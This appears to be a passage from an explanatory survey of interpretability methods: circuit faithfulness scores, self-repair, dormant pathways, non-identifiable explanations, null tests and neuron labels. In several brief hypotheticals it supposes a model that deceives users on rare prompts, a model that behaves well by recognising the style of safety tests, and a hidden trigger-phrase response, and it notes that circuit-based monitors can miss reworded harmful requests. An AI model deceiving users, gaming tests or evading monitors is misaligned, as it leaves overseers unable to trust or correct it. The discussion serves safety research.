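necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit removed / intact score)

The circuit in the example has a sufficiency of 80%. If the network still scores 1.0 without it, its necessity is 75%. These percentages mean little without a comparison, since a random part of the network might also do fairly well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranks above all 100.

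A circuit can be fully sufficient for a behaviour and still be only half of the mechanism that produces it. If a network has two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer, the first alone recovers 100% of the behaviour. Removing it does no harm because the second takes over, so its measured necessity is zero even though the network was using it.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced two more criteria to deal with such cases. A circuit *C* is complete if it keeps behaving like the whole model *M* when researchers remove the same components from both. Write *F* for the average score and *K* for any set of components in the circuit. The difference

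|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should then be small for every *K*. The first of the two identical circuits fails when *K* is that entire circuit, since nothing is left of the explanation while the model still works. A circuit is minimal if it contains no idle parts, meaning that for each component there is some set *K* such that, once *K* is gone, removing the component as well clearly changes the score. Both circuits together pass this test, because every part of one matters after the other is gone. Usage varies, however. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats completeness as another name for necessity.

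These scores are usually averages, which can hide large errors. Suppose the intact network scores 4.0 on each of two inputs, and the circuit scores 6.0 on one and 2.0 on the other. The circuit recovers 150% of the behaviour on the first input and 50% on the second. The average is 100%, although the circuit is off by 50% on both inputs. A value above 100% means the circuit produces more of the behaviour than the network does, and a negative value means it does worse than the corrupted baseline.

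### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed these criteria for a circuit that has since become the standard test case. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each (heads are the separate units that make up an attention step). The task, the one with Mary and John, is to identify the indirect object. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers measured its performance by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names before it converts them into probabilities. The average gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

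They worked backward from the output with path patching. Their corrupted inputs were sentences with three different names, so no name was repeated. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven groups. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. A second group passes this information on and steers the attention of the "name movers" away from the repeated name, so that they attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps because lower confidence reduces the penalty for mistakes during training. The heads matter only at particular words, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a position in the sentence.

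By itself, the circuit scored 0.46 less than the model, so it recovered 87% of the behaviour. This figure covers only the attention heads, because the researchers left all the MLPs running. In a separate test, the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

The completeness tests gave mixed results. When the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, the circuit and the model still behaved alike. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found one whose removal made the two scores differ by 3.09, almost the model's entire original score. These sets generally mixed heads from several groups and made no obvious sense. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%.

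Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit, without the heads that lower the correct answer's logit or those that serve as backups. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The simpler circuit therefore matched the model more closely on this measure, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was less complete.

### Scores that depend on the method

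Miller and colleagues later tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole heads with their average activations. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the scores rose substantially, and in the version closest to the original hypothesis the median was well over 100%. The scores fell when the researchers used activations from single sentences instead of averages, and fell again when they ablated heads at every word instead of only at the words where the circuit did not include them. The order of the two names at the start of the sentence also affected the scores. These were ordinary choices, since seven earlier studies of circuits had used seven different methods.

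Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so that every step was known. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. One connection carries only information about position. Zero ablation deletes this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with the information from another text, which is identical, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this program, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the correct circuit for the right kind of ablation. A statement such as "this circuit recovers 87%" is therefore incomplete without a description of what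 the researchers substituted for everything outside the circuit.

The scores also vary widely between individual prompts, which is harder to excuse. On the indirect-object task, the middle half of the prompts spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

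Wu and colleagues reply that the most extreme scores come largely from the formula. If the intact network scores only 0.01 above the corrupted baseline on some prompt, a circuit that is off by 0.5 recovers 5,100%. The same error on a prompt where the network scores 4.0 above the baseline gives 112.5%. They found that the worst scores tend to occur where the model's behaviour is weak. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports a similar instability on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and proposes a replacement metric. Weak behaviour explains most of the extreme scores, but not the inputs at 150% and 50%, where the network's behaviour was strong and the circuit missed by 2.0 both times. Reporting the raw error next to the percentage would distinguish these large errors from small ones inflated by the formula.

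A faithfulness score can also rank circuits wrongly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automatic methods had found for four language tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the intact model's answers less often on new prompts. Their explanation is that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it works with these unusual inputs. When they restored some of the intact model's signals, 96 of 100 misrankings reversed.

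The researchers had selected those 100 cases, so the true share may be lower. One of their measures also compares full probability distributions while the other compares only final answers, so the two can disagree even when neither is wrong. But the type of ablation greatly affected the results. On a task about comparing years, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of hand-edited circuits with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation, for the same circuits.

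### Components that compensate

After finding the name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all of them at once to check that they had not missed any. The model's score fell by only 5%, far less than expected, because other heads had started to copy the name. The researchers added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit.

Later work calls this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two changes in the raw score of the correct next word, the one that the network shows and the one that the missing head should have caused by itself:

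self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this compensation in models of several families and sizes, and on ordinary text as well as sentences about Mary and John. The compensation is also erratic. Later components may make up almost none of a head's contribution at one word and more than all of it at the next, so that removing the head raises the score.

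Spare components explain only part of this self-repair. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides its state by a number that reflects the state's size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the network divides by less and the remaining components affect the scores more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of the self-repair. In the indirect-object task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two of the heads that lower the right answer's score. These heads suppress names that earlier heads have favoured, so they lower the score less once the name movers are removed.

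A small effect does not show that a component was unimportant, because the necessity score underestimates any component that has a substitute. An engineer who deletes a circuit to remove an ability may find that the ability is still there. The opposite error occurred with the zebra finch, where silencing a region made it look more important than it was.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply returns its input. For an input *x*, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

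*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

The information travels through *h*₃. The first unit also holds *x* but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run on input 3 into a run on input 1. The units hold (3, 0, 3) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second. Replacing *h*₃ gives the correct output of 3. But the researcher could instead patch the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The two runs differ along this direction because *h*₁ differs, and the patch spreads that difference over both units, producing (2, 1, 1). The output is again correct, 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, so the researcher may conclude that the network stores its input in this direction, even though the direction contributes nothing to the output in normal use.

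Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They looked for the position of the repeated name in an MLP layer that seemed to play little part in the task. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. Patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer, which contains that direction, increased the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the component of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the effect of the patch fell to 13.5%. The layer has 3,072 activations but writes its result into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

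The method is not always at fault. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that kept nearly all its effect after the same correction and agreed with Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit. They recommend checking a patch this way before trusting it.

Researchers still dispute how often the illusion arises, as well as the idea of a dormant pathway. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) take an approach that doesn't require settling either dispute. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching separate parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. If one part moves the output three times as far as the whole state does, the rest must move it back by about twice the whole state's effect. A direction trained in the usual way had this threefold effect in one small model that judged film reviews. On a benchmark called CausalGym,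 such directions typically score two to three times as high as the whole state, which researchers had taken as a sign that the method isolates concepts unusually well. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the network's actual effect, most of the excess disappeared.

These problems have a common source. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that standard interventions often push activations into states that the network would not reach by itself. This may be harmless because later components ignore the difference, or it may activate a mechanism that the model otherwise never uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that these cases are hard to tell apart in a real network because nobody knows in advance which interventions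 succeed for the right reason. The same doubt applies to the Dallas experiment, where the intervention worked for some territories only at eight times the normal strength.

### The five dimensions

Since each measure can fail in its own way, Barez and colleagues propose judging an explanation on five dimensions and reporting all of them.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
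| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores that a method gives to components match the effects of changing those components? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Variation in the effect across paraphrases |
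| Causal validity | Are the components necessary and sufficient, and do they affect this behaviour more than others? | The necessity and sufficiency formulas |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand the explanation and use it? | Gain in people's accuracy when they predict the model's behaviour |

The dimensions are more useful as a checklist than as a grading system. Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds are arbitrary and that running every test may take too many resources for large studies. "Completeness" is also looser here than in Wang and colleagues' work. A circuit could affect the behaviour on every input, and so have full coverage, even if researchers missed a second copy of it elsewhere in the network. Separating the dimensions still helps, because success on one can easily be mistaken for success on another. For example, the indirect-object circuit does well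 on sufficiency but less well on completeness in the stricter sense. Two incompatible circuits may also both pass the causal tests.

### The missing share

Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit "typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance". They give no source for the figure and do not define "behavioural variance", so the estimate is best read as experienced researchers' rule of thumb. Variance explained also differs from the recovered share. A circuit that scored 80% of the intact network's value on every input would recover 80% of the behaviour but track all of the variation between inputs. Still, the estimate agrees with the general experience that a circuit small enough to study leaves out a good deal.

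For safety, how much of a model's behaviour a circuit misses matters less than which behaviour it misses. If a circuit reproduces the behaviour slightly too weakly on every input, the explanation may be good enough for most purposes. But suppose a model deceives its users on 10 prompts in 1,000, and a circuit reproduces its behaviour perfectly on the other 990 and not at all on those ten. The circuit recovers 99% of the behaviour when every prompt counts equally, but it misses all of the deception, which is what a safety team wants to know about. Barez and colleagues suggest that components outside a circuit may well be the ones that handle unusual cases, so this problem could arise in practice. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average, though this helps only if the test set includes prompts that trigger the dangerous behaviour.

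Prompts that people consider equivalent can also fall outside a circuit. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects and found two groups of sentence patterns whose circuits had almost nothing in common. They doubt that anyone can find one circuit for a whole task, because nobody can list all the ways of phrasing it. If they are right, a monitor based on the circuit for a harmful behaviour might miss that behaviour when a user words the request differently.

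An incomplete circuit can still reveal a real weakness. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small chooses a name by avoiding the repeated one, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. They also could not fully explain it, because some heads now attended to the second "Mary", a behavior that never appeared in the sentences they used to find the circuit.

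## Can conflicting explanations pass the same tests?

Wang and colleagues' circuit for GPT-2 small did well on most of their tests and led them to a real weakness, but another circuit might have done just as well, and researchers seldom look for one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) quote several papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task, as though there could be only one. They know of no paper that states this assumption.

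These papers assume that explanations are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would fix its value. For example, if *y* = (*a* + *b*)*x* and we can measure only *x* and *y*, we may learn that *a* + *b* is 5, but no amount of data would determine whether *a* is 2 or 4. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

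### Too little evidence, or too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may pass the same tests. One is underspecification, where the data fit many accounts. For example, if every negative film review in a data set is longer than every positive one, a probe that reads length fits the data as well as a probe that reads opinion. The other is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several pathways, each enough on its own to produce the behaviour.

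*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates overdetermination with a network that has one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A candidate circuit keeps both units, one or neither, and sets any it doesn't keep permanently to 0. The four possible circuits predict these outputs.

| | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, *A* forced to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* forced to 1 |
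|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit with *A* only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with *B* only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both units | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the circuits match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rejects the only complete account, the circuit with both units, and leaves the other two tied. Simplicity cannot break this tie, since swapping *A* and *B* leaves the network unchanged. Forcing each unit to 1 while the input is 0 identifies the complete circuit, because only the circuit with both units then predicts every output.

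The two problems therefore need different remedies. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance only very simple probes. To address overdetermination, they need to run more tests on the network, usually through interventions. The toy network was easy to test because its two routes were known in advance. In a large network, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal it.

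### Counting the explanations of a small network

If a network is small enough, researchers can list all the candidate circuits instead of stopping at the first good one. Méloux and colleagues did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran every possible part of the network by itself, and 85 parts computed the function perfectly. For each of these circuits, they searched for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched the activations. They found 536 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total. Then they worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tried only two algorithms,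 and both passed every interchange intervention, in a total of 159 different ways.

One worked example, from another network trained on the same function, shows where many of these readings come from. A neuron in the first layer indicates that the inputs are not both on, and its neighbour indicates that both are off. A neuron in the next layer can then be read as "the first of these is true" or as "at least one of these is true". No input can distinguish the two readings, because they would differ only if the inputs were both on and both off at once. The example also contains real redundancy, because either of two neurons can serve as the "or" gate.

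Some of the conflicts are less serious than the totals suggest. Two of the four algorithms that passed in that network are the same formula with every intermediate value reversed, which most people would call one explanation written in two ways. The test for circuits was also fairly lenient. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion would probably have rejected some of the 85 circuits, as it rejects the toy circuit with only one unit. But the 159 mappings passed the more demanding interchange test.

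The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median network had 38 circuit readings with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so a large model that has to use its neurons for many tasks may have fewer conflicting explanations. But size by itself doesn't seem to help. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. All of these networks are much smaller than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over, but they ask anyone who thinks it disappears at scale to show why.

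### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A more direct way to expose a flawed method is to apply it to a network that cannot contain what the method is meant to find. This is called a null test, and it usually uses a network with random weights. In an early and influential example from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, some of the maps still looked plausible. A user who saw a map that outlined a dog might have thought it showed how the classifier recognised dogs, even though the classifier could no longer recognise anything.

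Methods based on interventions can fail in the same way. The theory behind interchange interventions is causal abstraction, which holds that a network implements an algorithm if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. To apply it, researchers need an alignment map from activations to variables. They nearly always use linear maps, in which a variable corresponds to one or more directions in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that with no limit on the map's complexity, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

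The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each output can be produced by some activations. Under these assumptions, the map itself can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm on it, and pick activations that produce the required output. Because the map can do all this, the perfect match gives almost no information about the network.

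Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the task with Mary and John, using Pythia, a family of open language models. With a flexible enough map, models with random weights scored 100% on interchange interventions, although they could not do the task. The smallest trained Pythia models could also be matched to the algorithm without being able to do the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map is some evidence of what the network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial matches, but it assumes that networks store everything linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some concepts in other ways.

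Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on several randomised copies of each. For each of 100 features sampled from every autoencoder, a language model wrote a description from example texts, then used it to judge whether the words marked in other texts were words that activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

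A second control suggests why. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input to a trained model with fresh random noise, so that even a repeated word got a different input each time, the scores fell to about chance. A network with random weights still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations, and an autoencoder can pick out these patterns. The autoencoder's features may even correctly describe the little that a random network does, but they aren't evidence of anything learned. The two kinds of network did differ in a way that the usual scores don't measure. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one word or a few.

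### Features that change between training runs

Even on a trained network, an autoencoder's features depend partly on its random starting point. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same kind of autoencoder on the same data from a different starting point, often fewer than half of the features recur. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, as do broad groups of related features, but rare features vary much more. This is a problem for safety work because a feature for something like deliberate deception would probably be rare.

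There may be an innocent reason. If a model has far more features than the dictionary has room for, two runs could each find a different selection of real ones. The other possibility is that the activations do not determine the features at all. Picture the activations as a point on a map, three steps east and one step north of the origin, and suppose the dictionary contains these four features:

- east (one step east)
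- north (one step north)
- north-east (one step east and one north)
- south-east (one step east and one south)

The point could be three of "east" and one of "north", two of "east" and one of "north-east", or two of "north-east" and one of "south-east". Each answer uses two features, so we can't tell which is right by counting features.

Mathematicians have shown that this ambiguity goes away when the directions in a dictionary are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think many features in language models are probably too closely related to meet this condition. One recent proposal is to retrain the language model together with its autoencoder while forcing the directions apart. Each set of activations then has a single description, but it describes the retrained model, which may work slightly differently from the original.

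### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a dead fish in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social thinking. It argues that researchers should treat an explanation as scientists treat any other quantity inferred from limited data, and declare three things before they look for one:

- the questions that the explanation has to answer, including any about interventions, and how much weight each question gets
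- the kinds of explanation allowed, such as linear probes or circuits made of attention heads
- a measure of error, *D*, for the gap between a right and a wrong answer

The error of an explanation *e* is then

error(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

The best explanation is the one with the smallest error. It is identifiable if no other allowed explanation does equally well, apart from those that differ only in ways agreed in advance to be trivial. In the toy network, three circuits have zero error when tested only on ordinary inputs, but only one does when the tests also include forcing each unit to 1. If several explanations tie for best, researchers should report all of them. They should also report how much the result varies with the data and the random seed, as well as the smallest error, because even the best explanation may be poor.

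Researchers using this scheme can still choose questions that favour a preferred answer, but the scheme makes that choice visible. However, if several explanations answer every question perfectly, removing questions cannot single one out, because they will all still answer the remaining questions perfectly.

The last part of the proposal is a null test with a number attached. The researcher runs the same analysis on *B* randomised networks and calculates

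*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 randomised networks matches the trained one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine do, it is about 0.1, which is too high for most scientists to call the result significant. For many methods the test takes little compute, because the randomised networks don't need training.

The demonstration uses BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then checked whether the main directions in which the activations varied were correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, and a simple probe predicted the opinion better than chance, even though the network had never been trained. The correlations are fairly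 easy to explain, because about one in twenty of many comparisons will pass by luck and the researchers deliberately omitted the standard correction for this.

The probe is harder to dismiss, so they tested it again with 1,000 sentences, the trained BERT and 100 random copies. The probe did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, and by the usual standard each result would have counted as a discovery. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. This is probably because random layers scramble the words without erasing them, so a probe can still detect an "awful" or a "wonderful". BERT may well process opinions in some more interesting way, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it does.

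Other findings partly held up. Probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from those of the random copies, though this gap was much smaller than the gap between BERT and a simple baseline. The researchers also repeated part of an earlier study in which probes predicted places' coordinates from a model's activations. This time they kept the trained word representations of a small Pythia model and randomised only the layers after them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained layers do appear to add some geographic information.

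A null test guards against finding a mechanism where there is none, but it doesn't help in choosing between mechanisms. In the toy network, the circuit with only *A* and the circuit with only *B* would both pass, because randomising the weights would normally break either one.

### Choosing among the survivors

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually choose between them by simplicity or other merits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi developed criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability in 2025. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts them as a legitimate way to narrow the allowed explanations, but objects that they often leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that anyone should discard a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

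Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make simplicity more precise by measuring it in bits:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The corrections are whatever someone would have to add to an explanation to recover what the network really does. Suppose one explanation takes 200 bits and needs 50 bits of corrections, and another takes 120 and needs 110. The second has the smaller total, 230 against 250. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and choose the shortest explanation within it, rather than simply minimising the total, so with a limit of 80 bits of corrections they would choose the first. They apply the limit to each component the explanation covers, so getting the final outputs right is not enough.

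This offers a partial answer to Sutter and colleagues, since a very complicated alignment map would make an explanation long. The user still has to choose the limit, however, and the length also depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues show that breaking a network into simpler parts improves an explanation only if it saves more bits than are needed to relate the new parts to concepts a person already has. Nobody has a good way to measure how many bits that takes. The work is so far purely theoretical, and it would not settle the tie between *A* and *B*, because the two circuits have the same length.

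In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an explanation without trying to find the right one. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, which should leave the explanation unchanged. Then they check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is close to 1 if there is no detectable difference in resemblance, and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants.

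To test this, they needed models whose explanations they already knew, so they wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Pairs of models built from the same program scored high. Pairs built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. On the task with Mary and John, pairs of GPT-2 models averaged 0.73, pairs of Pythia models averaged 0.92, and mixed pairs averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

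If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one that shares its explanation. But Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had found to identify which components play no part, which they needed to know to make the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia. If those circuits were not unique, the comparison may have the same problem. Two models can also share an explanation that nobody has described correctly.

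### When it matters which explanation is right

The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists don't worry about which is true. Méloux and colleagues accept that one could view explanations of neural networks the same way, and ask only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour and help people control it. Defenders of distributed alignment search gave a similar answer when Makelov and colleagues showed that the method could activate dormant pathways.

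The relaxed view is reasonable when the surviving explanations agree about everything that someone intends to do. Any of the three matching circuits is enough for someone who only wants to predict the toy network's output. Switching the output off requires the third, because disabling *A* alone, as the circuit with only *A* would suggest, changes nothing.

Explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree about untried inputs. Suppose a model refuses all the harmful requests in a safety test. It might be detecting harm, or it might be detecting the style of the test. Both explanations predict every refusal that the testers saw. More prompts in the same style would not separate them, but a harmful request that looks nothing like a test might.

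## Can a person understand and use the explanation?

A person can't understand a network by reading the complete list of its weights, even though the list is a faithful description. A short story about the network may be satisfying to read but false. A useful explanation has to leave out most of the detail and still be true, which may not be possible for every network.

### Does a trained network have a short description?

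In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that a trained network can be explained in a way a person could understand. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the millions of weights that training produces may have no comparably short description.

Lillicrap and Kording compare two games to show why. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Any small set leaves out a great deal that would improve a player's game, which may be why instruction books have never captured Go well. Recognising objects also seems hard to condense. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable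 numbers, and people could not understand the compressed versions.

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty of describing a trained network compactly to the complexity of the world it learns about. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no general principle implies these facts. Some neuroscientists hope for a description like the physics of gases, which uses temperature and pressure instead of the positions of countless atoms. Lillicrap and Kording answer that this works for gases because the atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime's experience.

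This is a good argument that no short description could do the network's job, but an explanation rarely has to do that. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network trained to judge depth from pairs of images, which requires working out which points in the two images belong together. The network's weights showed that it mostly suppressed incorrect matches, though one might expect it to look for correct ones. Nobody could rebuild the network from that description, but a reader can learn something true and surprising from it about how the network works.

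In the Dallas example, similarly, a model needs a long table of which city lies in which state. Nobody can shorten the table, but the rule "find the state, then its capital" covers every row. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason to expect such rules. A network that handles inputs it has never seen must have learned regularities, and these make a shorter description possible. But a summary of the general rules would leave out any harmful behaviour stored in the table, such as a memorised response to one trigger phrase.

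### Measuring comprehension

People can feel that they understand an explanation when they don't, so researchers need to test what readers can do with it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an example that shows several ways to do this. Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts it gave the wrong range for the function's results. The proposed explanation was that the model had relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of following the arithmetic. Someone who understands this explanation should be able to do at least three things:

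- Predict behaviour on new inputs. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", should also trigger the error.
- Find the cause of an error. The reader should pick out the names and not, say, the length of the script.
- Propose a fix that works. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

Researchers can also check whether several readers independently interpret the same evidence in the same way. For the other measures, the useful number is the gain:

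gain = readers' score with the explanation − readers' score without it

The comparison matters because readers can often guess the answer from the input alone. A fake explanation is another good control. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses a study in which people tried to spot deceptive texts, and some of them saw words highlighted at random. If random highlights help as much as real ones, readers are not learning anything from which words the real ones mark.

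An explanation can help people with one task and hinder them in another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. The models all behaved identically, but only some participants could see how theirs calculated a price. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its outputs. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

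### Labels for neurons and features

A dictionary of 30 million features is too large for people to label by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced a method for scoring the labels given to neurons. A model is given only a neuron's label, such as "names of US states", and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of some text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score. Researchers later used the same approach for the features of sparse autoencoders.

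A high score does not show that the label is right. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the label may name something that tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds to all place names. In American election news, the label "names of US states" might predict its activity almost perfectly, but it would fail on a guide to France.

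In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear but wrong label.

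The researchers ran a blind test to check that they were not just seeing patterns everywhere. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences had produced strong activations or been picked at random.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
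| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were real, but they changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random directions did as well as neurons, so two readers can agree on a meaning for a direction that has no special role in the network.

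Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences with the highest activations in one collection therefore tend to be close neighbours with something in common, while those in another collection may share something else. They recommend testing any label on several collections.

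### Natural language autoencoders

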